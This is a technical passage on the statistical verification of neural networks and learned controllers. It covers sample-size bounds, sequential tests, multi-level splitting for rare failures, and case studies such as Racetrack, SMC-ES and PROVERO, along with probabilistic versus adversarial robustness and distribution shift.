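Testing whether the failure rate is below a limit can take far fewer runs than estimating the rate precisely. If the limit is 5% and 30 of the first 50 runs fail, there is little point in continuing, so a sequential test would stop early.

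The answer to either question depends on what counts as a failure. In GS and colleagues' tests, one controller for a four-legged robot failed to complete its task in only 1.5% of runs but broke the safety limit in 99.8%. A controller can also fail the task while staying within the safety limit, for example by ending every run before it can do anything unsafe. GS and colleagues therefore count a run as failed if the controller breaks the safety limit or does not complete the task.

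Some users record how close each run comes to failure, not only whether it fails. *Learning practically stabilizing output-feedback nonlinear controllers* (2026) simulates 150,000 runs of a learned controller and keeps the worst value of each safety measure. If the worst value is acceptable, a statistical bound limits how likely a new run is to do worse. The intuition is that if 150,001 runs are all drawn in the same way, the last one has at most a 1 in 150,001 chance of being the worst.

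### Racetrack: where a network crashes

Gros and colleagues tested their method on Racetrack, originally a pencil-and-paper game. A car has a position and a velocity on a grid and must reach the goal line without hitting a wall. At each step, the driver can change the horizontal and vertical velocity by −1, 0 or 1 each, which gives nine actions. The road is slippery, so an action fails with 20% probability and the car keeps its old velocity.

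The network driving the car had two hidden layers of 64 ReLUs each. Its 15 inputs described the car's position, velocity, and distances from the walls and the goal. Gros and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning, with a reward for reaching the goal and a penalty for crashing. They then estimated probabilities to within 0.01 at 95% confidence, and stopped any run after 10,000 steps.

They did not average over starting points. Instead, they made a separate estimate for every square of the track, with the car starting there at rest, and coloured the map by the results. (The 95% applies to each square on its own, so up to one square in twenty may be off by more than 0.01, which hardly matters for a coloured map.)

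On the smallest of the three tracks, the crash probability was mostly below 0.1. On the other two, it was above 0.5 over large parts of the map, even though Gros and colleagues had picked the best network from training for each track. The risk generally grew with distance from the goal, but it was also higher at particular places, such as the left turn before the goal on the smallest track.

A driver can avoid crashing without ever reaching the goal, for example by staying parked. Gros and colleagues therefore also estimated the probability of reaching the goal without a crash. They made the test harder by having actions fail 50% of the time, up from 20% in training. Even a perfect driver sometimes crashes under these conditions, so they used an exact model checker to compute the highest probability of reaching the goal without a crash that any driver could achieve from each square. The network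 matched this only near the goal line and did much worse elsewhere, so the action failures did not fully explain its poor results.

The maps also exposed faults in the training. Engineers usually track reinforcement learning with a learning curve, which plots the average reward over time. On the large track, the curve rose slightly between 70,000 and 90,000 practice drives, so an engineer would naturally keep the later network. That network was more likely to reach the goal overall, but its chance of doing so had dropped below 0.25 in an area near the start.

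On the ring-shaped track, the car can reach the goal by two routes. When every practice drive began on the starting line, the network happened to find the lower route first and never explored the upper one, so it learned nothing about that half of the track. Its learning curve did not show the gap. Starting the practice drives at random points fixed the problem.

Racetrack is far simpler than real driving because it has no other traffic and the network receives the car's exact position instead of a camera image. To test a network that works from images, the simulator would have to generate a realistic image for every state, which Gros and colleagues left to future work.

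### Three learned controllers

Zarei, Wang and Pajic (2020), in *Statistical Verification of Learning-Based Cyber-Physical Systems*, applied the method to physical systems with continuous motion. They drew random starting states for a car that must climb out of a valley and for a two-legged walking robot. For a magnet that hovers above an electromagnet, they drew a random target height. They then tested whether the probability of *success* was above or below various thresholds. Together, the tests narrow the probability down to a range:

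| System | Layers of the network | Requirement | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 25 and 15 neurons | Reach the hilltop within 4 seconds | Below 0.3 |
| | | Within 7 seconds | 0.3 to 0.6 |
| | | Within 10 seconds | 0.6 to 0.9 |
| Walking robot | 400, 400 and 6 neurons | Walk more than 2.4 units in 5 seconds without falling, tilting or drifting sideways | 0.88 to 0.98 |
| | | More than 3.0 units | 0.80 to 0.88 |
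| Hovering magnet | Seven layers of 5 neurons | Keep the total position error over 5 seconds below 1.05 | Below 0.5 |
| | | Below 1.10 | 0.5 to 0.7 |

These ranges follow the algorithm's answers, which the paper's discussion sometimes reverses. For example, the discussion describes the car as meeting a 90% requirement within 10 seconds, although the test put the probability below 0.9. For the robot, the paper prints the same threshold values as ε in one place and as 1 − ε in another. The table treats them as ε because only that reading makes a longer walk less likely than a shorter one.

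Zarei and colleagues chose sampling because the exact tools of the time could not verify their systems. Verisig, a leading tool for closed-loop systems, did not support ReLUs and could not handle the robot's layers of 400 neurons. Tools based on SMT solvers or mixed-integer programming supported ReLUs but not the nonlinear physics of the systems around the network.

The tests were also quick. The average number of runs ranged from about 2 to about 330, and the slowest test took 55 seconds on a desktop computer. Few runs are needed when the true probability is far from the threshold, as when testing whether a car that rarely reaches the hilltop does so 90% of the time. The test with about 330 runs checked whether the magnet meets its 1.10 limit more than half the time, and the true probability was probably close to one half. But none of the thresholds came near the failure rates that a safety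 regulator would ask about, such as one in a million.

To check the method, Zarei and colleagues repeated each test 100 times and counted how often it gave the same answer. The agreement was nearly always as high as it should have been. The clearest exception was again the magnet at 1.10, where only 92 of the 100 repetitions agreed even though the permitted error was 5%. This could be chance, but the algorithm also recalculates its error level after every batch of runs and stops as soon as the level is low enough. An unlucky streak therefore has more chances to produce a wrong answer than if the level were calculated once at the end.

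### Training a network until it passes

Sampling produces failing runs, and an engineer can train on them. Curcio, Mancini and Tronci (2026), in *SMC-ES*, turned this into an automatic procedure. The "ES" stands for evolution strategy, a training method that makes random changes to the network's weights, simulates the altered networks, and shifts the weights towards the changes that worked best. The procedure works with scenarios, each of which consists of a starting state and a sequence of disturbances:

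1. Draw a small set of scenarios.
2. Train the network until it is safe in all of them, and note the lowest reward that it earns in any.
3. Sample new scenarios at random. If the network is unsafe in some of them, or earns too little, add those to the set and return to step 2.
4. If the sampling finishes without a failure, return the network with a certificate.

The loop resembles the training of barrier certificates in the previous section, but it uses random sampling instead of a solver. The resulting certificate has ε = δ = 0.01, which means that, with 99% confidence, the network is unsafe or falls short of the stated reward in at most 1% of scenarios. A network must pass well over 1,000 random scenarios in a row to be certified.

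Curcio and colleagues first gave the same test to 25 ready-made networks from a public collection, which control walking and hopping robots in a physics simulator. They checked only safety, which for these robots mostly means staying upright. Six passed, including four that controlled the one-legged hopper. None of the four networks for the humanoid robot passed.

Curcio and colleagues used SMC-ES to produce a certified network for every robot they tried. The humanoid's certified minimum reward was 12,240, higher than the best rival method's reported average of 11,888. The four-legged robot's certified minimum was 6,505, well below the best rival's average of 10,133. The humanoid's certificate allows a fall in up to one scenario in a hundred and covers only runs of a fixed length, so it does not support their claim that the humanoid never falls, whatever its initial state.

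The certified networks take a lot of computation to train. Training the humanoid took 16.6 hours on up to 1,000 processors, or about 10,900 hours of computation in total, while rival methods take about 5 to 20 hours on a single graphics processor. Much of the difference comes from the evolution strategy, which needs far more simulation than standard reinforcement learning.

Repeated checks also weaken the confidence. A network whose failure probability is slightly above 1% has up to a 1% chance of passing a check by luck. If the loop produces ten such networks in a row, the chance that at least one passes can be almost 10%. D'Argenio and colleagues solve the same problem, which arises when they compare many strategies, by dividing δ among the checks. When the number of checks is not known in advance, each round can use a fixed fraction of the remaining δ, such as half, so that the total never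 exceeds δ. The published SMC-ES algorithm instead uses the same δ in every round. The practical effect may be small, because a network that fails in 5% of scenarios has practically no chance of passing 1,000 in a row, so only networks very close to the limit benefit from luck.

The study of drones and pole balancing by Curcio, Cao and Caccamo builds on SMC-ES. Their version begins with a small region of starting states in which a simple linear controller is provably stable if a linear model of the system is accurate. It then enlarges the region one direction at a time, as long as training still produces a network that passes the 1% check. The final region was 6.14 times the size of the original for the pole and 224.04 times for the drone. The pole's state has 4 dimensions and the drone's has 12, so if these figures compare volumes, both regions grew by about the same amount in each direction,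 an average of about 57%. As the region grows, the guarantee also changes from a proof about a linear model to a bound of 1% on sampled failures.

The final networks were then tested on a real cart and a real drone, with a powerful fan as a disturbance. The networks succeeded, while the linear controller failed to fly the drone against the fan. Networks from the first stage of training, which had passed the same 1% check on the small region, did worse. One of the two could not keep the pole balanced, and neither completed the drone's course in a detailed simulator from the manufacturer. Their certificates may still have been correct, because they covered only the starting states and disturbances that the sampling drew from, in the simulator used for the runs.

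## How many samples a statistical guarantee needs

A few hundred simulated runs can support the claim that a controller fails at most 1% of the time. Supporting the claim that it fails at most once in a million runs takes about three million runs, and some safety standards require even lower failure rates. These sample sizes come from the binomial distribution in the previous section.

### A clean record

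Suppose an engineer decides to simulate n runs and to accept the network only if all of them pass. A bad network, with p greater than ε, passes a single run with probability less than 1 − ε, so it passes all n with probability less than (1 − ε)ⁿ. To keep this risk within δ, the engineer needs

(1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ δ,  or  n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε)

With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 298.07, so 299 clean runs are enough. For small ε, ln(1 − ε) is nearly −ε, and ln 0.05 is nearly −3, so n ≈ 3/ε for 95% confidence. A limit of 0.001 takes 2,995 runs, and one in a million takes about 3 million.

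The rule often rejects networks that meet the limit. A network that fails in 0.5% of runs has half the failure rate that a 1% limit allows, yet it completes 299 runs without a failure only 22% of the time. To pass 95% of the time, a network would have to fail less than about once in 5,800 runs.

The engineer can permit a few failures and still get the same guarantee by doing more runs. This takes 473 runs with one permitted failure, 628 with two, and 773 with three. Under the three-failure plan, the network with the 0.5% failure rate passes about 46% of the time. But the engineer has to choose the plan before the first run.

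### Estimating the rate

An estimate of p takes more runs than a clean record. Okamoto proved in 1959 that the observed rate K/n exceeds p by ε or more with probability at most e^(−2nε²), and the same holds for falling short. Giving each direction half of δ leads to

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

This bound is also called the Hoeffding bound, after a more general inequality. It requires 18,445 runs for an estimate within ±0.01 at 95% confidence.

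The Clopper-Pearson interval needs fewer samples than Okamoto's bound because it uses the exact binomial probabilities. It contains every failure probability p for which the observed number of failures, K, is not too unlikely. Its upper end is the p at which K or fewer failures would have probability δ/2, and its lower end is the p at which K or more would have that probability. After 5 failures in 500 runs, the 95% interval runs from about 0.3% to 2.3%. Okamoto's bound gives 0 to about 7%, because the same width has to work for every p, and most values of p are much harder to estimate than one near 1%.

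If K is zero, the upper end of the Clopper-Pearson interval is the value of p that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = δ/2. This is the clean-record rule with δ/2 in place of δ, because the other half of δ is used for the lower end.

Budde and colleagues explain that the Clopper-Pearson interval needs the most runs when half of all runs fail. An engineer who knows nothing about p and wants ±0.01 at 95% confidence can therefore plan for that worst case of 9,701 runs instead of 18,445.

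The textbook interval, K/n plus or minus about two standard errors, is unreliable for rare failures. If no run fails, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval shrinks to the single point p = 0, even after only ten runs. Budde and colleagues give an example in which an average depends on a one-in-a-thousand event. After 500 runs, the textbook interval contained the true average only about 39% of the time, instead of the nominal 95%, because the event had not occurred in most samples.

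### What the number of runs depends on

| ε | Clean record, 95% | Clean record, 99.9% | Estimate within ±ε, Okamoto, 95% | Estimate within ±ε, Clopper-Pearson, 95%, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 299 | 688 | 18,445 | 9,701 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 6,905 | 1,844,440 | About 961,000 |
| 0.000001 | About 3.0 million | About 6.9 million | About 1.8 trillion | About 960 billion |

The number of runs without a failure needed to show that the failure probability is below a limit ε grows as 1/ε, so a limit ten times stricter takes ten times as many runs. Estimating the probability to within ε takes a number of runs that grows faster, as 1/ε², so an estimate ten times as precise takes a hundred times as many.

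Higher confidence requires comparatively few extra runs, because the number of runs depends only on the logarithm of δ. Hérault and colleagues chose δ = 10⁻¹⁰, which is 500 million times smaller than 0.05. In Okamoto's formula with ε = 0.01, using their δ instead of 0.05 raises the number of runs from 18,445 to 118,595, a factor of about 6.4.

None of these formulas depends on the network's size, type or number of inputs. A network with a billion weights needs the same number of runs as the three-unit network of the running example. *SOCRATES* (Pham, Li and Sun, 2020) describes an analysis platform whose statistical engine works on all the kinds of network the platform supports, including recurrent networks, which none of the eight other tools in the paper's comparison could handle.

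An estimate within ±0.01 is useless for a rare failure, so the engineer will want p to within, say, 10% of its own value. The standard error of K/n, relative to p, is about 1/√(np), so a 10% error requires about 100 observed failures. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives 10ʳ⁺² as the number of samples needed for a failure probability of 10⁻ʳ. A probability of one in a million therefore needs 100 million runs, over thirty times as many as a clean record needs.

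### Stopping when the evidence is clear

The previous section mentioned sequential tests, which stop early when the answer is clear. The standard one is Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which updates the evidence after every run. The user names two failure rates to tell apart, for example 1% and 2%. After n runs with K failures, the test computes

R = (0.02ᴷ · 0.98ⁿ⁻ᴷ) / (0.01ᴷ · 0.99ⁿ⁻ᴷ)

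R is the probability of these results at a failure rate of 2% divided by their probability at 1%. Each failure doubles R, and each clean run multiplies it by 0.98/0.99, or about 0.99.

Let α be the permitted chance of rejecting a network whose rate is 1%, and β the permitted chance of accepting one whose rate is 2%. The test accepts the network as soon as R ≤ β/(1 − α), rejects it as soon as R ≥ (1 − β)/α, and otherwise asks for another run. With both error rates at 5%, the thresholds are 1/19 and 19. (They are a slight approximation, and the true error rates can reach 5.3%.)

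If no run fails, R drops below 1/19 after 291 runs, and the test accepts. Each failure doubles R, and it takes about 68 more clean runs to halve it again. Five failures in the first 56 runs push R above 19, and the test rejects.

Wald's formulas give an average of about 850 runs for the test if the true failure rate is 1%, and about 680 if it is 2%. A test with a fixed number of runs and the same error rates takes nearly 1,600. The running example, with a failure rate of 0.22%, would need about 340 on average.

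Rates between 1% and 2% form the indifference region. A network in this region may pass or fail the test, and neither error rate limits how often each happens. Passing therefore supports the claim that p is below 2%, not that p is at most 1%. Tests also take longest in this region, averaging about 1,200 runs near 1.4%.

A clean-record plan, which rejects the network at the first failure, would support the same statement after 149 runs. The sequential test needs 291 because it can continue after a failure, which gives a bad network more chances to pass.

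### Looking too often

Wald's thresholds let an engineer check the results after every run and decide whether to stop. Doing the same with a fixed plan invalidates its guarantee.

Extending a test after a failure raises its error rate. Suppose an engineer plans 299 runs with no failures allowed, sees one failure, and continues to 473 runs, where one failure is allowed. A network with a failure rate of 1% passes the first plan 5.0% of the time, but the option to extend raises its chance of passing to 7.6%. A further extension to 628 runs, with two failures allowed, raises it to 9.3%. Each plan on its own has an error rate of at most 5%, but the engineer accepts the network if it passes any of them.

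Stopping once an interval looks narrow has a similar fault. A Clopper-Pearson interval is narrower when the observed rate is close to zero. If the sample happens to contain too few failures, the interval is therefore both too low and too narrow, and the engineer stops too early. If it happens to contain too many, the interval is wider and sampling continues, which tends to correct the estimate. Budde and colleagues found this kind of stopping rule in several well-known tools. They calculated that, with a target of ±0.05 at 90% confidence, such intervals contain the true value less than 90% of the time for some values of p. Okamoto's interval does not have this problem because its width depends only on n and δ, so a target width fixes n in advance.

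Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) prove in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* that if someone keeps recomputing one of the usual intervals indefinitely at a sufficiently high confidence level, there are failure rates for which at least one interval is certain to miss the true value. They found that most published methods for learning the probabilities of a Markov decision process from samples make this mistake, which invalidates the methods' proofs of correctness.

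One fix is to sample in two steps. The engineer uses part of δ for a rough first estimate of p, then uses the rest to calculate how many more runs the final interval needs. If the first step shows that p is at most a few per cent, the second can take far fewer runs than the worst case of 9,701.

Another repair is to give each look its own share of δ, with the shares adding up to at most δ. In the scheme mentioned in the previous section, each round uses half of what is left. Kueffner and colleagues show that this is a poor choice for an estimate updated at regular intervals. If δᵢ is the i-th share, the logarithm of 1/δᵢ grows as fast as the number of runs, so the confidence interval stops shrinking. Making δᵢ proportional to 1/i² avoids this.

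Dividing δ this way treats each look as a separate experiment, although successive looks share most of their runs. A confidence sequence uses this overlap. For each candidate rate q, it computes a ratio like Wald's, with q in the denominator and the average of the earlier runs in place of the fixed 2%. If q is the true rate, the chance that this ratio *ever* reaches 1/δ is at most δ. With δ = 0.05, the engineer rules out every q whose ratio has reached 20. The remaining rates form a valid interval whenever the engineer stops. Kueffner and colleagues' tool, which combines such sequences with more selective sampling, needed on average one-fiftieth as many samples as earlier methods.

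### Testing many properties

Suppose a network violates 100 different properties, each in slightly more than 1% of runs, and an engineer tests each separately with 299 runs. About five of the tests will pass by luck. The engineer may then wrongly report those five properties as established, each "with 95% confidence".

The remedy is again to divide δ, this time by the number of properties, m. The chance that at least one of the m results is wrong is at most the sum of their individual error chances, so if each error chance is at most δ/m, all the results hold with confidence 1 − δ. For 100 properties and an overall δ of 0.05, each test uses 0.0005 and needs 757 clean runs instead of 299. The same 757 runs can test all the properties, because this limit holds even when the errors are related.

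In an early example, *How to Learn a Model Checker*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2017) trained neural networks to predict whether a physical system would reach an unsafe state. They used hypothesis tests to certify each network's accuracy, rate of false alarms and rate of missed dangers. For all three guarantees to hold together with 95% confidence, each would need an error chance of about 1.7%.

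The number of statements can be much larger, because some tools estimate every transition probability in a Markov decision process, which may have tens of thousands of transitions. The number of clean runs needed for each statement grows only logarithmically as its share of δ shrinks, so dividing δ = 0.05 among 10,000 statements only quadruples it. The shares need not be equal. *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) assigns little or none of δ to transitions where the structure of the model makes an estimate unnecessary. Together with better confidence intervals, this reduced the number of samples by a factor of up to 100.

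### The running example

The running example fails from about 0.222% of its starting points. A test of 299 random starts therefore finds no failure about 51% of the time (0.99778²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.51). When that happens, the engineer reports with 95% confidence that p is at most 1%.

The report is still true, because a limit of 1% leaves room for a flaw of this size.

With a limit of 0.1%, the system should not pass, and it has only about a 0.13% chance of doing so, since passing requires all 2,995 runs to succeed. The engineer needs about 1,350 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, and would need about 1.35 million if the spike were a thousand times narrower.

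### Splitting a rare failure into common steps

Multi-level splitting uses information from runs that almost failed, which plain sampling ignores, so it can reach failures far too rare for plain sampling. Kahn and Harris introduced the idea in 1951 to estimate how often particles pass through a barrier. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) adapted it to neural networks in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*.

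The method needs a score s(x) that measures how close an input x comes to violating the property, with s(x) ≥ 0 meaning a violation. For an image classifier, the score can be the highest output for any wrong label minus the output for the right one. The method's settings are the number of samples N, a fraction ρ, such as 0.1, and a number of random moves M.

1. Draw N inputs from the input distribution and compute their scores.
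2. Set a level L that the best 10% of the scores reach. If this would put L above zero, use zero instead. Record the fraction of inputs that reach L.
3. Discard the other inputs, and copy the survivors at random until there are N again.
4. Change each copy by M small random moves, rejecting any move that takes the score below L. This spreads the copies over the region where the score is at least L.
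5. Repeat from step 2 with the new inputs until the level is zero.

The estimate of p is the product of the recorded fractions. If 10% of the inputs survive each of the first six rounds and 30% of the inputs in the seventh are violations, the estimate is 0.1⁶ × 0.3, or 3 in 10 million, even though every recorded fraction is at least 10%.

If no violation exists, the levels keep rising but never reach zero. Webb and colleagues therefore stop when the running product falls below a cut-off, P_min, and report p as zero.

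The main test needed known answers, so it used 500 properties that exact verifiers had already settled for a small network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. Violations exist for 172 of the properties and not for the other 328. The test compared splitting, run with N = 10,000, M = 1,000 and ρ = 0.1, with 10 billion plain samples per property.

Both methods reported zero for all 328 properties without violations. Splitting found a violation of each of the other 172, but plain sampling missed the 8 whose violations were rarest. A typical run took about 3 seconds with splitting and 3 minutes with plain sampling. The two estimates agreed closely where violations were common enough for plain sampling to measure.

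Ten billion plain samples with no violations still support the claim that p is at most about 3 in 10 billion for those 8 properties, but they could not show that a violation exists.

At these settings, each round of moves evaluates the network 10 million times, so plain sampling needs far fewer evaluations when the failure probability is one in a thousand. Splitting needs fewer when failures are rare enough, because a failure ten times rarer adds one more round to splitting but multiplies the number of plain samples by ten.

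Webb and colleagues also tried larger networks, including an image classifier with about 2 million parameters. Splitting took 5 to 15 minutes per estimate there, while 5 million plain samples took about an hour. The estimates again agreed where both methods were feasible. Unlike plain sampling, splitting was affected by the number of inputs. The colour images in one dataset, which have about four times as many inputs as the handwritten digits in another, needed more random moves for the same accuracy.

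### Whether the splitting estimate is a guarantee

A violation that splitting finds is a real counterexample, but the estimate of p is less reliable. It is correct on average if the scores vary continuously and step 4 produces perfect random samples from the region above the level. A finite number of moves does not produce such samples, and the copies remain correlated with the survivors they came from. Even an estimate that is correct on average is not a confidence bound, because a single run can give a value that is far too low.

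Webb and colleagues therefore give no equivalent of δ for a given number of samples. In one experiment they set P_min to about 10⁻¹⁰⁹. If the procedure stops there and reports zero, the result comes with no stated confidence that p is below 10⁻¹⁰⁹.

The procedure can go wrong if the spike in the running example is a thousand times thinner, so that p is about 2 in a million, and the score is the final state x₃. The first 10,000 starting points will probably all miss the spike. Everywhere else x₃ is one eighth of x₀, so starts close to 1.0 score best and the survivors gather there. Small moves cannot take a copy back to the failing starts near 0.8804, because the procedure rejects the lower-scoring points on the way. The levels then rise towards 0.125 without ever reaching 1, and the procedure reports that p is zero. Plain sampling might miss the spike too, but 10,000 runs without a failure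 would support only the true conclusion that p is at most about 0.03%.

Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021), in *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, came closer to a guarantee. Their version replaces only the lowest-scoring sample in each round. If every replacement were a perfect, independent sample, the number of rounds before all samples are violations would follow a known distribution with an average of about N · ln(1/p). They use this distribution to calculate how many rounds without reaching that point are enough to conclude that p is below a chosen limit. With N = 2, a limit of 10⁻¹⁰ and a 1% chance of error, 64 rounds are enough. At 40 network evaluations per replacement, this takes about 2,600 evaluations, while plain sampling would need 46 billion samples with no violations.

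The calculation is exact only for perfect replacements. Tit and colleagues prove that their procedure approaches this ideal as the number of moves per replacement grows, but the proof gives no guarantee for 40 moves.

Tit and colleagues tested the method on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that steer unmanned aircraft away from collisions, with five properties for each network. Using a limit of 10⁻⁵⁰, the method certified all 107 cases that an exact verifier had proved. It also certified 9 cases that the verifier had rejected, and it gave the same answers in all ten repetitions. Tit and colleagues attribute these 9 cases to the limit being too high. But a flaw with probability below 10⁻⁵⁰ would cover, on average, less than one ten-billionth of the range of each of the network's five inputs, which is finer than ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can resolve. Samples that got stuck, as in the thin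 spike example, seem at least as likely an explanation.

Tit, Furon and Rousset later used the network's gradients, which show how each input affects the score, to find better moves (*Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation*, 2023). This is more efficient, but the method no longer treats the network as a black box.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used splitting on small language models to estimate how often a random input makes a particular word fragment the model's top choice. The probabilities ranged from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵. Text can't be changed in small continuous steps, so they fitted a probability distribution to the activations in the model's last layer and moved those. The fitted distribution can be wrong, and some of the sampled activations may not correspond to any text. The reference values for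 the rarest fragments are also rough, because they come from about 4 billion plain samples. At a probability of 10⁻⁹, that many samples contain about four hits, which gives a standard error of 48%. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not certified bounds.

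## Is a small failure probability enough?

Researchers disagree about whether a network is safe enough if sampling shows that it fails in at most one run in a thousand. Some argue that engineers accept small measured risks in other machines, and that almost no useful network would meet a requirement of zero violations. Others answer that a failure rate is an average over inputs the tester chose, while the inputs that matter may come from an attacker or from unusual conditions.

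### The case for accepting a small risk

In *Robustness of Neural Networks*, Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019) call the usual worst-case definitions "too strong" for networks that nobody is attacking. The strictest definition, global robustness, requires any two inputs within a small distance d of each other to get the same label. If inputs vary continuously, no useful classifier can satisfy this, because a chain of small steps connects any two images, so every image would have to get the same label.

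Local robustness, the property in the digit-classifier example, applies to one chosen image at a time. Mangal and colleagues find it too strong, because it forbids a change of answer on any nearby image, however improbable, and too weak, because it does not cover images that nobody chose to check.

Their alternative, probabilistic robustness, draws both inputs x and x′ from the input distribution D:

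Pr( ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ L·‖x′ − x‖, given that ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ d ) ≥ 1 − ε

Here f(x) is the network's output, the bars measure distance, and L limits how fast the output may change. If two random inputs are close together, their outputs must also be close, with probability at least 1 − ε. To check this, Mangal and colleagues propose using symbolic analysis to find every region where a violation might occur, then sampling inside those regions. They had not yet tested the method, and their algorithm compares the sampled estimate with ε without giving a confidence level.

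Mangal, Nori and Orso, in *Checking Probabilistic Properties of Neural Networks via Symbolic Methods and Sampling*, add that training is random, so it is very unlikely to produce a network that behaves correctly on every possible input. *RoMA* (2021) makes a similar case for aerospace, where systems run for years on a large scale and are more likely to encounter random disturbances than an attacker's inputs.

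Worst-case robustness also has a price. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, compared training methods on 229 image classifiers. These are their results for one type of network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs:

| Training | Correct on clean images | Answer survives random noise | Correct under the strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.85% | 97.64% | 0% |
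| With random noise added | 94.17% | 99.12% | 0% |
| Adversarial (on attacked images) | 83.83% | 99.63% | 46.34% |

The noise column counts only images that the network initially classified correctly. Adversarial training lowered ordinary accuracy by 11 percentage points, and attacks still succeeded on more than half of the images. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows that for some classes of problem, probabilistic robustness requires no more training data than ordinary learning and reduces accuracy by almost nothing, even when the permitted failure probability is very small.

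### What the average hides

The same table also supports the other side, because the standard network withstands 97.64% of random noise but no attacks. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared noise and attacks under the same limit, which let each colour value change by up to 16 on a scale from 0 to 255. Under uniform random noise, the CIFAR-10 network kept its correct answer 97.21% of the time. AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, found a damaging change for practically every image in all 12 combinations of network and dataset tested.

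A calculation shows how the two figures can be so far apart. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. Suppose that a classifier's score is a weighted sum of them, with weights of equal size w, and that each number may change by up to e. An attacker who changes every number by e in the harmful direction moves the score by 3,072·e·w. If the changes are instead drawn uniformly at random from the same range, most of them cancel, and the standard deviation of the total is e·w·√(3,072/3) = 32·e·w, so the attack moves the score by 96 standard deviations of the noise.

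The average also doesn't show which images are at risk. For about 90% of the images, the standard network in Zhang and colleagues' table changed its answer under at most 1% of noise samples. The overall failure rate was 2.36%, so the other 10% or so must account for more than 60% of the failures.

### PROVERO: does random failure predict attacks?

In *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Baluta, Chua and colleagues argue that a "controllably small" chance of failure is enough for many applications. They also tested whether random sampling reveals anything about attacks. Their tool, PROVERO, checks the adversarial density, which is the fraction of images the network misclassifies among those near a given image.

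The user chooses a threshold θ, a margin η and an error chance δ. If the density is at most θ, PROVERO answers "yes" with probability at least 1 − δ. If it is above θ + η, PROVERO answers "no" with at least that probability. The algorithm tries the cheapest comparisons first, between rates that lie far apart:

1. Compare 0 with θ. If the sample clearly favours the lower rate, answer "yes".
2. Compare θ + η with 1. If the sample clearly favours the higher rate, answer "no".
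3. Otherwise, halve both gaps by moving their outer ends towards the threshold, and repeat.
4. Once the gaps have shrunk to η, compare θ directly with θ + η in one large test.

Each test gets an equal share of δ. With θ = 0.1, η = 0.001, δ = 0.01 and a true density of 0.3, PROVERO needs 4,246 samples, while the simple estimate Baluta and colleagues compare it with needs over 55 million.

As with the sequential test, a "yes" rules out only densities above the upper rate, θ + η. One of the main experiments used θ = 0.0001 and η = 0.001, so a "yes" there supports only the claim that the density is at most 0.0011.

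Baluta and colleagues ran PROVERO on 33 digit classifiers with up to about 90,000 hidden units and five photograph classifiers with roughly 15 to 50 million. It reached an answer for more than 95% of the digit cases, with a limit of 10 minutes per image, and 98% of the photograph cases, with a limit of about 33 minutes. ERAN, a verifier that tries to prove that no nearby image is misclassified, ran out of time on all five photograph classifiers. On the digit classifiers, it was inconclusive for more than half of the images once the permitted change exceeded 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

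To compare density with attacks, the PROVERO paper measured the largest radius around each image at which PROVERO still returned "yes" for θ = 0.001, and the smallest change with which an attack succeeded. Across 25 images per network, the correlation between the two averaged 0.858 for the PGD attack and 0.844 for the C&W attack. It was much weaker for some networks, such as the photograph classifier Inception-v3 (0.58 for PGD and 0.49 for C&W).

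So images that withstand more random noise usually also need a larger change for an attack to succeed. Baluta and colleagues suggest also using the measure to compare the robustness of two networks, but their correlations are across images within one network. The comparison between networks can fail, as Zhang and colleagues' table shows. Training with random noise reduced failures under noise from 2.36% to 0.88% but left the network just as defenceless against the strongest attack.

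Density is the right measure for some systems. One is randomised smoothing, a defence against attacks that adds random noise to many copies of an input and returns the most common answer. The designer chooses the noise, so the input distribution is known exactly. By contrast, PROVERO samples uniformly, so it measures a share of the volume around an image, which may not match how often a camera would produce those images. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024), a survey, advises readers to check whether an input distribution comes from the problem itself or was constructed by the tester.

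### When the deployed distribution differs from the tested one

Let F be the set of inputs on which the system fails. Testing has shown that D(F), the probability of F under the tested distribution, is at most ε. In use, inputs follow a different distribution, Q. How large can Q(F) be?

One way to limit it uses the total variation distance τ, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that D and Q assign to any one set of inputs. F is such a set, so

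Q(F) ≤ D(F) + τ ≤ ε + τ

Another way uses a ratio. If Q makes no set of inputs more than r times as probable as D does, then

Q(F) ≤ r·D(F) ≤ rε

If ε comes from a statistical test, both limits hold with the same confidence as the test.

The running example reaches the second limit. Its failure probability is 0.22% when starts are uniform on [0.8, 1.0]. Suppose that in use they are uniform on [0.88, 0.89], a range one twentieth as wide that contains all the failing points. Then r = 20, and the failure probability is 20 times as high, at 4.4%. The total variation distance is 0.95, so the first limit would allow a failure rate of up to 95%.

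Now suppose the system starts at exactly 0.8804 5% of the time, perhaps because a machine tends to come to rest there, and otherwise follows D. The ratio r is infinite because D gives any single point probability zero. But τ is only 0.05, and the failure probability is 5.2%, close to the first limit. Neither limit is always the better one, and a small ε does little to offset a large shift.

The ratio also applies to groups within the tested inputs. If 2% of the test drives took place at night, switching to only night driving gives r = 50, so an overall failure rate of 0.1% is compatible with a rate of 5% at night. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (2020) describes a search for the worst group of a chosen size, which would reveal such a weakness before deployment.

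For controllers, both limits apply to whole runs, where small changes multiply from step to step. The Racetrack stress test raised the chance that an action fails from 20% to 50%, which made a single failure 2.5 times as likely and ten failures in a row about 9,500 times as likely.

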